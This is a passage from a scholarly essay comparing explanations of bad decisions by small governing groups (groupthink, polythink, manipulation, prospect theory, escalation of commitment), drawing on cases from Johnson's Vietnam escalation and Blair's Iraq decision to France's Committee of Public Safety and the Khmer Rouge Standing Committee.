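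The main meeting took place four days later. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, before Johnson entered the room, officials were already discussing when to tell the public, and one suggested a statement of "total unanimity". Johnson then asked whether anyone opposed McNamara's plan. Ball said he foresaw "a perilous voyage" but would support a decision to go ahead. Johnson pressed him for an alternative and gave him the afternoon to present one.

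Ball used it to argue that the United States could not win. He proposed making demands that the South Vietnamese government would refuse, so that it would ask the Americans to leave, and he expected the communists to take over afterwards. Johnson asked whether every ally would then think America a paper tiger. Ball replied that it would look worse if the mightiest power in the world could not beat guerrillas. McGeorge Bundy objected that withdrawal would go against "all we have said and done", and Rusk and the ambassador to Saigon, Henry Cabot Lodge, also sided with McNamara.

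Johnson also questioned the generals, asking what would stop North Vietnam from matching 100,000 more Americans with 100,000 more of its own men. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saw a 50-50 chance that North Vietnam would send more troops, but thought larger enemy units would be easier to destroy. Johnson's question was a good one, but Wheeler answered it poorly and nobody followed up.

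The political scientist David Barrett thinks it is a myth that Johnson was isolated. He found that Johnson heard and took seriously a good deal of advice against sending troops, some of it from people outside the lunches, such as Vice President Hubert Humphrey. But after Humphrey argued for getting out of Vietnam, Johnson kept him away from discussions of the war for a year, according to Washingtonian's *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (2014).

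Berman and Barrett can both be right, since a president may listen carefully to objections after deciding to overrule them. But at least one decision was still open during the July meetings. The cable of 17 July also reported that Johnson would try to get the reserves called up, and by the end of the month he had dropped that idea.

### Pessimists who escalated anyway

Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts went further than Barrett. In *The Irony of Vietnam* (reissued by Brookings in 2016), they argue that the decision-making system worked, in that it brought the gloomy forecasts to light. In their account, successive presidents knew that victory was unlikely and did what seemed necessary to avoid losing.

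There were many gloomy forecasts. Ford's *Revisiting Vietnam* describes a group of officials who tested Rostow's theory of bombing in early 1964. They predicted that Hanoi would answer escalation with escalation, and that the United States might then have no graceful way out. In a war game that followed, the players reached an imaginary 1970 with 500,000 American troops in Vietnam, a stalemate, and draft riots at home.

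But forecasts are of little use if they don't reach the person deciding. Ford found that Rostow told Rusk that bombing might well make Hanoi call off the war, obscuring his own reviewers' conclusion. In October 1964 Ball wrote a long attack on the policy. McNamara discussed it only with Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, and later admitted that they should have taken it to the president at once. Johnson's closest advisers acted in 1964 as what Janis called mindguards.

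That excuse no longer held by July 1965, when Ball told Johnson to his face that the war was unwinnable. In *The War Bells Have Rung*, a study of Johnson's telephone calls from that summer, the historian George Herring portrays him as certain of what he must do but deeply sceptical that it would succeed. Johnson told the meeting of 21 July that losing now seemed to him more dangerous than risking more troops. His reasoning fits Gelb and Betts's account, as well as Kramer's view that Janis underrated politics. It also resembles the gambling to avoid a loss that Kertzer and colleagues found in both groups and individuals.

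### Eisenhower in 1954

Burke and Greenstein, in *How Presidents Test Reality*, came closest to a controlled comparison. In 1954 the Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement, besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and President Eisenhower had to decide whether to intervene. His advisers were divided over whether to fight, as Johnson's were in 1965, and he decided against it.

Eisenhower's advisory system was very different from Johnson's. Officials from several departments argued over each policy paper before it reached the National Security Council, and Eisenhower chaired 329 of the council's 366 meetings. He wanted his advisers to disagree in front of one another as well as him. Johnson's advisers mostly wrote separate papers. Rusk, Ball and William Bundy each submitted one on 1 July 1965, according to University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on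 2 July 1965*. In *Advice and Dissent*, the journalist Schieffer took the comparison as a warning about what a mania for secrecy can do to a president.

The two cases differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. Ford points out that the United States was an onlooker in 1954, whereas by 1965 it was stuck. Eisenhower was a former general who could judge military advice for himself, and he too usually handled emergencies in small meetings and by telephone. Despite his elaborate system, he started the programme that led to the Bay of Pigs. The comparison still gives some reason to prefer open argument among advisers, because its two cases are more alike than Cuba and Vietnam, which Janis contrasted. But it covers only one decision by each of two presidents.

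### Escalation of commitment

Gelb and Betts explain why Johnson would not accept defeat in 1965, but not why he became willing to commit more and more to the war. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one has already chosen it. Barry Staw demonstrated it in 1976 with 240 business students, who played the role of a company's finance director. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, while others learned that someone else had chosen. They all then found out how the chosen division had done and split another $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million from those who had not.

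Deciding in groups does not seem to prevent escalation. Max Bazerman and colleagues found in 1984 that groups that had made the first choice also escalated, and Glen Whyte found in 1993 that groups escalated more often than individuals and to a greater degree. Majority voting alone may account for some of Whyte's result.

Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy had all helped make Vietnam policy under Kennedy, so when they advised Johnson in July 1965 they were judging their own earlier work. Read described another way in which one escalation can lead to the next. Each time Johnson escalated and no disaster followed, the people who had warned of one lost credibility. If an adviser says that bombing a certain bridge may bring China into the war, and China does nothing, colleagues will discount the same warning about the next bridge, even if it is much closer to China. William Bundy told the interviewers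 that officials were aware of this danger.

### How Johnson changed course

At the end of January 1968 communist forces launched the Tet offensive, attacking cities across South Vietnam. The military asked for about 206,000 more troops. Johnson gave the request to Clifford, his incoming secretary of defense, who asked the Joint Chiefs how many men they would need to win and how long it would take. They could not tell him. Clifford had advised against escalation in 1965 but supported the war afterwards. He now began trying to persuade Johnson to negotiate.

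He had help from the "Wise Men", senior former officials and generals whom Johnson occasionally consulted. In November 1967 nearly all of them had told Johnson to persevere. They met again in late March, heard briefings from the State Department, the CIA and the military, and joined Johnson on 26 March for a lunch that the LBJ Library lists as "regulars plus added group". Most now thought that the United States should start to disengage, including Ball and even McGeorge Bundy, who had argued against Ball in 1965. The next day Johnson had two of the briefers, General William DePuy and George Carver of the CIA, brief him too. On 31 March he announced that he was halting the bombing of most of North Vietnam and would not run for re-election.

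Clifford and the Wise Men were not the only cause. Johnson had already turned against the large reinforcement by the time the Wise Men met, and he faced a run on the dollar and a challenge from within his own party. The Wise Men's change of heart fits Staw's experiment imperfectly, since several of them had helped to make the policy they now rejected. But they no longer held office and did not have to defend the policy every day.

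The lunch group mostly ratified what Johnson was inclined to do and did not drive him into the war. McNamara and McGeorge Bundy pressed him to escalate in 1965, but the calls that Herring studied show that he already felt he had no choice. On bombing targets, the civilians at lunch sometimes held the generals back. A ruling committee would probably have done no better in 1965, because a vote on 21 July would have gone heavily against Ball. A committee might have made a difference in 1967, when Johnson could remove McNamara from the discussion by giving him another job. If the president had not controlled the members' seats, McNamara could have stayed and kept arguing, though he would still have needed to win over Rusk or Rostow.

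## Rival explanations of bad decisions at the top

Johnson's advisers disagreed about Vietnam more than Janis's theory would predict, and Johnson could change the balance of opinion by changing who advised him. Scholars have proposed several other explanations for bad decisions at the top: the members may be too divided or too new to one another, someone may be steering them, or they may see only losses ahead. It matters which explanation is right because the remedies conflict. More argument might help a group that agrees too easily, but it would make a deadlocked group worse.

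### Groups that are too divided

Mintz and Wayne (2016), in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, use "polythink" to describe a group too divided to reach a coherent decision. They place it at the opposite end of a scale from groupthink, with good decision-making in between. In such a group, officials speak for their departments, parties or personal beliefs, and compete to persuade the leader. They select facts that suit them, keep information from rivals and leak stories to damage plans they oppose. The leader then puts off deciding or picks a compromise. For example, Obama promised as a candidate to withdraw from Iraq in 16 months, some commanders wanted 23, and he settled on 19.

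Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan showed several of these signs. On 30 August, General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, warned that the insurgency might become impossible to defeat unless his forces gained the initiative within a year. His assessment soon appeared in the Washington Post. He wanted about 40,000 more troops, while Vice President Joe Biden favoured a smaller effort aimed at al-Qaeda. In November someone leaked cables in which the ambassador in Kabul, Karl Eikenberry, argued against a large increase. A column in The Patriot Post (2009) complained of "three months of leaks and recriminations". On 1 December Obama announced that he would send 30,000 troops and begin withdrawing them in July 2011.

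The same events also fit a more favourable reading. According to CESRAN's *The Groupthink Model*, Obama took three months because he wanted to avoid the mistakes of Johnson in 1965 and George W. Bush in 2002–3, who had not properly debated the alternatives. The review ended in a decision, and with the extra troops expected from allies, the increase came close to McChrystal's request. The withdrawal date is better evidence of polythink, because it reassured the sceptics but the Taliban could also learn from it how long they might have to wait.

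### Groups that are too new

In what Stern and Sundelius call newgroup syndrome, members conform because their group has no settled norms yet. People who have just begun working together do not know how much disagreement their colleagues will tolerate, or whose job it is to raise a problem, so they wait for a cue from the leader or from whoever sounds most confident. This conformity should fade as the group develops its own habits.

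*Beyond Groupthink* (1997), edited by 't Hart, Stern and Sundelius, includes a chapter that applies the idea that groups decide worse when their members are new to each other to the Bay of Pigs, which Kennedy's advisers faced within three months of taking office. Their better performance in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits the theory, and so does Leana's finding that strangers held back more information than students who had worked together. But by 1962 the advisers had also lived through a humiliating failure, and they may have improved because of that lesson rather than because they knew each other better.

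Unfamiliarity among advisers is a weaker explanation for the decisions made at Lyndon Johnson's Tuesday lunches. Rusk and McNamara had worked together since 1961, yet the range of advice narrowed after 1966. A group can get used to keeping quiet as easily as to speaking frankly, and if it does, more time together will make the problem worse.

### Groups that someone steers

Members can also end up supporting a policy they opposed without changing their minds. Maoz argues in *Framing the National Interest* (1990) that this happens when someone manipulates how the group decides, and that researchers may mistake the result for persuasion.

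Suppose a cabinet has three equal factions and must choose between invading a neighbour, making a limited raid and doing nothing. The hawks prefer invasion, then a raid, then nothing. The moderates prefer a raid, then nothing, then invasion. The sceptics prefer nothing, but think half measures are worst, so they rank invasion above a raid. Two thirds of the ministers would rather do nothing than invade. But if the chair first asks them to choose between a raid and doing nothing, the hawks and moderates carry the vote for a raid. If the chair then asks them to choose between a raid and invasion, the hawks and sceptics carry the vote for invasion.

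The moderates could prevent this by voting to do nothing in the first round, even though they prefer a raid. But in experiments Maoz cites, only about 30% of choices were strategic in this way.

Maoz's evidence includes Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon. In December 1981 most of Israel's cabinet rejected a plan for a large invasion. Over the following months, Defence Minister Ariel Sharon and Prime Minister Menachem Begin made at least five failed attempts to win support for some kind of invasion. In April 1982 the cabinet approved an air strike on Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) bases. Sharon and Begin hoped that the PLO would respond by heavily shelling Israeli villages, which might win over the doubters, but it did not. In May a majority backed a limited invasion, but seven of the 18 ministers voted against it and the government shelved the plan.

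The cabinet finally approved a limited operation in early June. On 21 and 22 June, despite a ceasefire, Sharon had troops advance along the Beirut–Damascus highway without the cabinet's approval. When ministers found out, they ordered him to stop, and he refused. By the time they met on 24 June, the advance was nearly complete, and they approved the rest of it. How far Sharon and the army's chief of staff exceeded their authority in the war is still disputed, according to Middle East Forum's *First Lebanon War 1982*. Even so, the cabinet had restrained its leaders for months before the war, and it lost much of that power once soldiers were fighting and the choice was whether to pull them back.

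### Groups that see only losses

In 1989, Glen Whyte proposed that many supposed cases of groupthink were gambles to avoid a loss. He drew on prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had published in 1979. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the status quo, and that each further unit of loss hurts slightly less than the one before. Whyte later found that groups escalate their commitment to failing projects more than individuals do.

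Suppose that losing an amount x feels as bad as x to the power of 0.88, the exponent that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated. A certain loss of 100 then feels like 57.5, while an even chance of losing 200 or nothing feels like 53, so the gamble seems better although the average loss is the same. If we ignore the theory's separate adjustment for how people weigh probabilities, someone would accept up to about a 54% chance of losing 200 to avoid the certain loss, even though a 54% chance means an average loss of 108.

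A group can amplify this preference, because majority voting exaggerates a leaning that most members share and discussion may strengthen it further.

The political scientist Rose McDermott has used prospect theory to explain President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in April 1980. After more than five months of failed diplomacy, further waiting seemed certain to bring humiliation, while a rescue offered a chance to recover everything. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed the mission and resigned over it. Tetlock and colleagues had classed the decision as vigilant rather than as groupthink, so loss framing may explain a gamble that groupthink does not.

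The experiments in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* support the effect of framing, but not the idea that groups amplify it.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Dissent | Speed | Risk | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Members suppress it | Fast | Depends on what the leader and group first favour | Persists while the group stays closed and the leader directive |
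| Polythink | Open, often leaked | Slow | Compromise or inaction | Persists while members' interests conflict |
| Newgroup syndrome | Members are unsure whether to voice it | Fast | Follows the leader | Fades as norms develop |
| Manipulation | Someone excludes or outmanoeuvres it | Suits the manipulator | Suits the manipulator | Ends when others gain control of the process |
| Prospect theory | May be open but ineffective | No clear prediction | Gambles when options look like losses | Changes with the reference point |

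### Britain and the invasion of Iraq

Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is a good case for comparing these explanations. The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 and published Cabinet records and advice to ministers that governments normally keep secret.

By convention, the British Cabinet is a ruling committee with collective responsibility for the government's most important decisions. But Prime Minister Tony Blair settled most questions about Iraq with one minister at a time, or with Foreign Secretary Jack Straw, Defence Secretary Geoff Hoon and a few officials. The Iraq Inquiry listed eleven points at which a wider group of ministers should have discussed the policy. One concerned Blair's message to Bush of 28 July 2002, which included "I will be with you, whatever". Only officials in Blair's office saw the message before he sent it.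 Straw received a copy afterwards, but Hoon did not.

Iraq came up at 26 Cabinet meetings between late February 2002 and 17 March 2003, but the inquiry counted only five substantive discussions. Despite Blair's promises, ministers had no substantive discussion of the military options before 17 March, three days before the invasion.

Newgroup syndrome does not explain this well. Blair had been prime minister for almost six years, and Hoon told the inquiry that the pattern of Cabinet meetings was well established when he joined in 1999. Blair's government had also consulted more widely in the past. The head of the civil service recorded 21 ministerial discussions of Iraq in the year to January 1999, and 46 ministerial meetings on terrorism and Afghanistan in the months after the 11 September 2001 attacks. But the Cabinet committee responsible for defence and overseas policy last met on Iraq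 in March 1999.

Polythink fits the planning for after the invasion better than the decision to invade. Foster (2016), in *Chilcot Iraq report*, describes how government departments failed to share vital advice about the aftermath. Before the war, fear of polythink may have done more harm than polythink. Hoon thought Blair did not expect Cabinet to make key decisions mainly because Blair worried about leaks.

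The evidence for groupthink is mixed. The Irish Times' *Chilcot a catalogue of catastrophic failure on part of UK elites* describes groupthink in the intelligence services, which did not consider that Saddam Hussein might have no weapons of mass destruction. The Chilcot inquiry suggested that a senior minister from outside the departments involved could have countered any tendency towards groupthink. One candidate was Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary known to doubt the policy. But Cook, who was outside the inner group, did not censor himself, and he resigned on the eve of the parliamentary vote. Within the group, Straw sent Blair a minute on 11 March proposing what to do if Britain failed to win a second United Nations resolution. Blair discussed the options with him the next morning and decided to keep supporting the United States.

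Blair's control of the process explains more. He chose who took part, and British ground forces had already deployed by 17 March, so ministers were confirming a course that would have been hard to reverse. The Conversation's *Iraq war 20 years on* adds that the attorney general came under pressure to give a more definite view when he gave Blair's office conflicting legal advice for ministers to discuss. However, IBTimes UK's *Chilcot report* notes that the inquiry found Cabinet was not misled on 17 March. Blair said that most ministers agreed with him and that none could have been unaware of the issue. His habit of working quickly with a few people could have produced the same result without any intention to deceive. The Institute for Government argues that the inquiry paid too little attention to the pressure of the American timetable.

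Blair's words offer some support for prospect theory. He told the House of Commons that it had to choose between "retreat" and holding firm, and that backing away would make future conflicts "infinitely worse". In his memoir he wrote that breaking with Washington would have done major long-term damage to the alliance. The inquiry doubted this, since the alliance had survived disagreements over Suez and Vietnam. If Blair saw staying out as a certain loss, that would help explain why he accepted the risks of war. But a speech meant to win a vote is weak evidence of what he privately thought a year earlier. And someone who expects worse wars later may regard fighting now as the cautious choice.

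Blair's control over who took part and his determination to stay close to Bush therefore explain the decision best. A committee that included Cook would have heard stronger objections, but it could still have chosen war if Blair was right that most ministers agreed with him.

### Can these accounts be proved wrong?

Mintz and Wayne accept that disagreement alone is not polythink, and also require most of the other symptoms. They propose comparing the options and criteria that each member considers. If one adviser compares an attack with sanctions on military grounds, and another compares sanctions with talks on diplomatic grounds, they share one option out of three and no criteria. This measures how varied a group's thinking is, but a group with varied views may argue productively. Mintz and Wayne allow for "productive polythink", and cite Bush's decision to send more troops to Iraq as a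 relatively balanced process. To show that disagreement did harm, a researcher would need more specific evidence, such as a warning that one department withheld from another.

Some evidence could support either groupthink or polythink. Mintz and Wayne expect both to limit the options a group reviews and to discourage it from reconsidering rejected ones. They cite the ostracism of Colin Powell, Bush's secretary of state, as an example of what can happen under polythink, but Janis might have called it pressure on a dissenter, a symptom of groupthink. They also suggest that a polythink group may make a risky shift. That fits poorly with the experiments, in which groups usually polarize only when their members lean the same way.

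Researchers sometimes also apply both labels to a single episode. Mintz and Schneiderman (2018), in *From Groupthink to Polythink in the Yom Kippur Decisions of 1973*, find groupthink among Israel's leaders until the evening of 5 October and polythink early the next morning. Barr and Mintz (2017), in *Did Groupthink or Polythink Derail the 2016 Raqqa Offensive*, attribute the American-led decision to attack the Islamic State's capital in Syria to groupthink, and the problems in carrying it out to polythink. Such changes may be real, since urgent news can break up a false consensus overnight, but researchers who can switch labels whenever the evidence changes can explain almost any decision.

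Many writers also apply a label only after a decision has gone wrong. History News Network's *History Suggests Biden Should Ditch His Yes-Men* blamed advisers' fear of disagreement for the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. Polythink research is less open to this criticism because Mintz (2023), in slides on Israeli cabinet decisions, lists the successful 1976 hostage rescue at Entebbe as a case of polythink.

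Better records could refute each account in a particular case. Groupthink would be the wrong explanation if private papers showed that members had examined the alternatives and sincerely agreed, and polythink would be wrong if a divided group chose a coherent policy without delay. If a group with the same leader and members became more conformist as it aged, that would count against newgroup syndrome. Prospect theory would fail if leaders who privately saw only losses chose the safer option, but researchers would have to establish how those leaders saw the choice before looking at what they did. Manipulation is the hardest to test because, as Maoz acknowledges, a manipulator's purpose is extremely difficult to establish. Researchers can at least ask whether including the people who were left out would have changed the decision.

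Recent applications of groupthink rarely meet these standards. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review applies it to the US–Israeli war with Iran, but also cites dominant leaders and the public's tendency to rally behind them, so it is hard to tell what groupthink contributed. In Jewish Insider's *Dennis Ross says Israelis suffered ‘groupthink’ leading up to Oct. 7* (2025), the former American envoy says Israel had all the information it needed to avoid being surprised by Hamas in 2023, but a failure to use information could have causes other than groupthink.

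Stein (2024) attributes strategic surprise partly to politics. Leaders' priorities reinforced the prevailing view of an enemy when the two agreed. When they conflicted, leaders overrode estimates that war was likely. Stein concludes that no technical or organisational reform can remove this political cause. If so, a leader may hear a warning in a better-run meeting and still have reasons to ignore it.

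## Revolutionary ruling committees in France and Cambodia

Two revolutionary committees made full use of their shared final authority, unlike Blair's Cabinet, which barely used the final authority it shared over the war in Iraq. The Committee of Public Safety governed France at the height of the Revolution, in 1793 and 1794. The Standing Committee of the Communist Party of Kampuchea (the Khmer Rouge) governed Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979.

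Both committees presided over mass killing. The historian Donald Greer counted nearly 17,000 death sentences in France during the Terror and estimated the total number of deaths, including people who died in prison or were killed without trial, at 35,000 to 40,000. In Cambodia, execution, hunger, overwork and disease killed perhaps 1.5 to 2 million people out of a population of about eight million.

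### Twelve men and a monthly vote

The National Convention, France's elected assembly, created the committee on 6 April 1793, the day after a leading French general, Charles Dumouriez, defected to the Austrians. France was fighting most of its neighbours and a royalist revolt in the Vendée, in the west. The committee had nine members at first, and the Convention had to renew its powers every month.

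In July the deputies dropped Georges Danton, the committee's leading figure, and over the summer they added new members. According to Archontology's *France*, Maximilien Robespierre joined on 27 July, Lazare Carnot and Claude-Antoine Prieur on 14 August, and Jacques-Nicolas Billaud-Varenne and Jean-Marie Collot d'Herbois on 6 September. World History Encyclopedia's *Committee of Public Safety* says Billaud and Collot were added to placate the followers of the radical journalist Jacques Hébert after an insurrection the day before. One earlier member resigned that month, which left twelve.

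The twelve divided the work. Carnot ran the armies, Prieur the arms workshops, Robert Lindet the food supply and Jeanbon Saint-André the navy. Bertrand Barère spoke for the committee in the Convention, while Billaud and Collot corresponded with the deputies it sent to the provinces. Robespierre, Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon dealt mostly with general policy and later with police. In *Twelve Who Ruled* (1941), R. R. Palmer portrays them as an overworked government in an emergency, with Robespierre as its best-known member but not its dictator.

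Several members normally signed each order, but in practice the man in charge of the subject drafted it and his colleagues added their names. Carnot said after the Terror that he had signed many papers without reading them. He was defending himself at the time, but the amount of paperwork makes his claim plausible. If so, the signatures made the members share the blame for decisions that only one or two of them had examined. A member could still refuse to sign. Lindet refused to sign the order for Danton's arrest in March 1794, and he stayed on the committee and was not executed.

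The deputies kept re-electing the committee for ten months, although their power to replace it at any monthly vote should have been a strong check.

### From the law of Prairial to Thermidor

In September 1793 the Convention passed the Law of Suspects, which led to hundreds of thousands of arrests, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Power Struggles in the Reign of Terror*. A December 1793 law put local officials and travelling deputies under the committee's control, partly to stop them from using violence on their own authority.

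The committee then had its critics on both sides executed. Hébert and his allies, who wanted harsher measures, went to the guillotine in March 1794. Danton and the journalist Camille Desmoulins, who wanted milder ones, followed on 5 April, along with Marie-Jean Hérault de Séchelles, a member of the committee itself. Robespierre may have resisted at first. Billaud told the Convention that July that Robespierre had leapt up in a fury when Billaud first denounced Danton in the committee. But Robespierre went on to supply notes for the case against his old ally.

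On 10 June, or 22 Prairial in the revolutionary calendar, Couthon presented a new law on political trials, and Robespierre pushed it through the Convention. The socialist politician Jaurès wrote in *Socialist History of the French Revolution* that it created "terribly vague crimes" and freed the accuser from proving anything. Juries could only acquit or impose death. Assailants had threatened Collot and Robespierre a few weeks earlier, so fear of assassination may have influenced the timing.

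The Revolutionary Tribunal in Paris had sent 1,251 people to the guillotine in the 14 months before the law. It sent 1,376 in the next 47 days, raising the average from about three a day to 29. Those figures overstate the change in France as a whole, because the government had closed most provincial tribunals in May and moved their capital cases to Paris. Nationally, executions had peaked in the winter, after the government's forces defeated the rebels in the Vendée and Lyon.

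The law split the government. The Committee of General Security, which ran the political police, resented having had no say in it. Some deputies tried to confirm that only the Convention could send one of its own members for trial, but Couthon and Robespierre made them back down. Members of the Committee of Public Safety quarrelled so loudly that they moved their meetings to a more private room. Carnot also clashed with Saint-Just over how to run the war. Robespierre mostly stopped attending, but the tribunal's daily death toll did not fall.

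On 26 July Robespierre told the Convention that it must purify the committees, but did not say whom he meant. Many deputies therefore had reason to think they were next. Some of those who turned on him the next day, 9 Thermidor, had been more violent than he had. Collot had overseen mass executions in Lyon, as had Joseph Fouché, who helped to organise the plot against him. The Convention had Robespierre, Saint-Just and Couthon arrested and guillotined. Within days it repealed the law of Prairial and required a quarter of the committee to leave each month.

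The surviving members then had a strong motive to blame their dead colleagues. Archives parlementaires' *Discussion concernant les dénonciations* records that by 3 October 1794 deputies were debating accusations against Billaud, Collot and Barère. Much of what historians know about the committee's private quarrels comes from men in this position.

Historians have since studied the politicians' own fear. In *The Coming of the Terror in the French Revolution* (2015), Timothy Tackett argues that the deputies did not begin as fanatics. Years of rumour and some real betrayals, such as the king's attempted flight in 1791, led them to see conspiracy everywhere. In *Choosing Terror* (2013), Marisa Linton shows that the leaders were also terrified of one another, since any of them could be accused of being a false patriot. This helps explain why the monthly vote failed. A deputy who opposed the committee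 and lost might die for it, and he could not tell how many others would vote with him. The deputies acted against the committee only when staying silent seemed as dangerous as opposing it.

### The Standing Committee in Phnom Penh

Cambodia's Standing Committee answered to no assembly. Khieu Samphan, the regime's head of state, later told investigators that it had seven members: Pol Pot, Nuon Chea, Ieng Sary, Son Sen, Vorn Vet, Sao Phim and Ta Mok. The party's statute gave authority to a larger Central Committee, but he called the Standing Committee the supreme body in practice. *A Short Speech by Nuon Chea* (Chen, 2012), a report on the hearings where prosecutors presented this evidence, says the committee met at least every ten days.

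The hearings took place at the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), which the government and the United Nations set up to try surviving leaders. The ECCC's *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018) describes how the leaders hid their identities and ruled in the name of "Angkar", the Organisation.

Khmer Rouge troops took Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975 and immediately began emptying it, including its hospitals. The court found that they forced out two million people (White and Cheang, 2014, *Guilty as charged*). Soldiers often told residents they would be away for only a few days.

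The ECCC's indictment records the leaders' conflicting accounts of who made this decision. Nuon Chea, the party's deputy secretary, told a journalist that it came from the "Party Centre" and that "individuals each helped a little to originate ideas". Ieng Sary, the foreign minister, wrote in 1996 that Pol Pot had decided without his knowledge, but he also said that a committee of four, which included himself and Nuon Chea, made all decisions. The objection he claimed to have raised with Pol Pot in 1974 concerned the difficulty of emptying Phnom Penh rather than the cruelty. He said he had warned that it would be much harder than emptying the small towns of Stung Treng and Kratie.

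The party had evacuated several towns before it evacuated a city of millions, so the final evacuation looked like an extension of existing practice. Johnson's advisers similarly moved from reprisals to a land war.

### What the minutes record

Few internal records of such a regime survive, but the Documentation Center of Cambodia lists minutes of Standing Committee meetings from October 1975 to February 1976, and others exist from March. The minutes cover salt production, a military hospital, an airfield and border talks with Vietnam, much of which is ordinary government business.

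The Documentation Center of Cambodia's *Minute of the Standing Committee* for 11 March 1976 names eight people at a meeting about the resignation of Prince Norodom Sihanouk, the former king who had served as the regime's figurehead. Only four of the seven committee members that Khieu Samphan listed were there. Sao Phim and Ta Mok, who each ran a large zone of the country, were absent, and Chen's list for a meeting in February doesn't include them either. The group that met in the capital may therefore have lacked the members who best knew conditions in the countryside.

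According to another record that Chen quotes, Khieu Samphan asked the committee to "take pity on" Sihanouk. The leaders kept him in the country as a powerless dignitary instead of killing him. So someone could plead for restraint in these meetings, at least for a famous man who was useful abroad. The minutes contain no similar plea for the people the party had driven from the cities.

The leaders knew what was happening to those people. A party record of their August 1975 tour, held by the court as *Record of the Standing Committee's visit to the Northwest Zone* (2013), reports that the "new people" from the towns were short of food and medicine and that many had fever.

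On 30 March 1976 the party's leadership set out who could decide to "smash" (its term for killing) people inside and outside its ranks. Zone committees could decide for their own areas, the General Staff for the central army, and bodies at the centre for the rest. This procedure gave victims no protection, since one committee's approval was enough. The rules also put local leaders in charge of a purge whose victims could later include them.

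### Rice targets and the purge

The party wanted an average harvest of three tons of rice per hectare, roughly three times the usual Cambodian yield before the war. In June 1976, leaders told a zone conference to reach the target that year. Districts also competed for praise, and the Central Committee honoured three model districts with a red flag. One was Tram Kak, where the ECCC later found that people had died of malnutrition, overwork and sickness.

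An impossible target can cause a famine even if nobody at the top intends one. Suppose a district plants 1,000 hectares, harvests 1,000 tons and needs 700 for food and seed, so it can spare 300 for the state. The district's secretary fears arrest for missing the target and reports 3,000 tons. If the state then takes a quarter of the reported crop, it collects 750 tons and leaves 250, about a third of what the district needs.

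When harvests fell short, the leaders looked for saboteurs instead of lowering the target. Chen cites party instructions published in August 1977 that put the three-ton goal beside orders to clean out the enemy. The party sent suspects from its own ranks to S-21, a prison in Phnom Penh where at least 11,742 people died, according to the ECCC. Interrogators tortured prisoners into naming accomplices. If each confession led to an average of 1.5 further arrests, ten prisoners would lead to 15 arrests in the first round, about 22 in the second and about 76 in the fifth, even if there had never been a plot.

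The purge reached the top of the party. The party put Koy Thuon, a former zone secretary, under house arrest in 1976. In 1978 it arrested the zone secretaries Chou Chet and Ruos Nhim and then Vorn Vet, the deputy prime minister. Sao Phim killed himself that June as the centre's forces closed in on him. The Standing Committee lost two of its seven members in six months.

### What made the committees more extreme

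Several of the same pressures appear in both countries, though the evidence for each is uneven.

| Pressure | France | Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing zealous members | The Convention added Billaud and Collot to satisfy radicals | The 1963 party congress endorsed revolutionary violence and promoted Ieng Sary and Sao Phim |
| Treating moderation as treason | Danton and Desmoulins died after urging clemency | Missing a target or questioning policy could count as sabotage |
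| Removing dissenters | The committee had one of its own members and its leading critics killed | The purge reached two of the seven members |
| War and siege | Invasion and the revolt in the Vendée | Armed conflict with Vietnam from May 1975 |
| Secrecy | Members hid their quarrels from the public | The leaders hid even their names |
| False reports | Prison informers described imaginary plots | Officials exaggerated harvests and prisoners gave false confessions |

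Removing its mildest members can make a committee harsher without any group polarization, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose nine members, ranked from 1 (the mildest) to 9 (the harshest), decide by majority. Member 5, in the middle, has the deciding vote. If the committee expels members 1 and 2, the deciding vote passes to member 6, and if it then expels 3 and 4, to member 7.

Neither case fits that arithmetic neatly. The French committee lost only Hérault before Thermidor, and its purges of outsiders removed extremists as well as moderates. In Cambodia, the court found that Sao Phim, Vorn Vet and the others had shared the leadership's criminal aims until their own fall, though some accounts say Sao Phim resisted the killings. Nuon Chea's defence also cast suspicion on him, but for a different reason. It argued that the party had split and that Vietnam was behind the trouble.

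Purges probably made these committees more extreme more by frightening the surviving members than by removing moderates. A member who has seen a colleague killed for seeming soft has a reason to propose something harsher than he believes in, and colleagues who think he is sincere may try to outdo him. This outbidding resembles the social comparison seen in experiments, except that members who fell behind risked death. In France it can be seen in the autumn of 1793, when the Convention brought the radicals' allies into the government. In Cambodia it is easier to see among local officials, who competed over harvests, than in the Standing Committee, whose minutes stop before the worst of the purge.

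Secrecy had different effects in the two countries. The French committee's members concealed their disputes, but the Convention still met in public and had the legal power to remove them. Cambodians did not officially learn that a communist party governed them until September 1977. They had no assembly that could remove the leadership, as the Convention did in Thermidor, and the regime fell only when Vietnam invaded.

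### Ideology, war or one man

Many historians of France have explained the Terror as a response to war. The committee took shape during an invasion, and Greer found that more than 70% of the death sentences came from the regions of civil war. But the law of Prairial came after the worst danger had passed, and executions in Paris continued at a high rate after the victory at Fleurus on 26 June 1794. War therefore better explains why the deputies created such a powerful committee than why the committee went on killing.

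The timing in Cambodia fits this explanation even less well. American bombing and a brutal civil war had helped the Khmer Rouge to grow, but the Khmer Rouge emptied the capital on the day they won the war. The Vietnamese communists captured Saigon two weeks later, after a longer war, and did not empty it.

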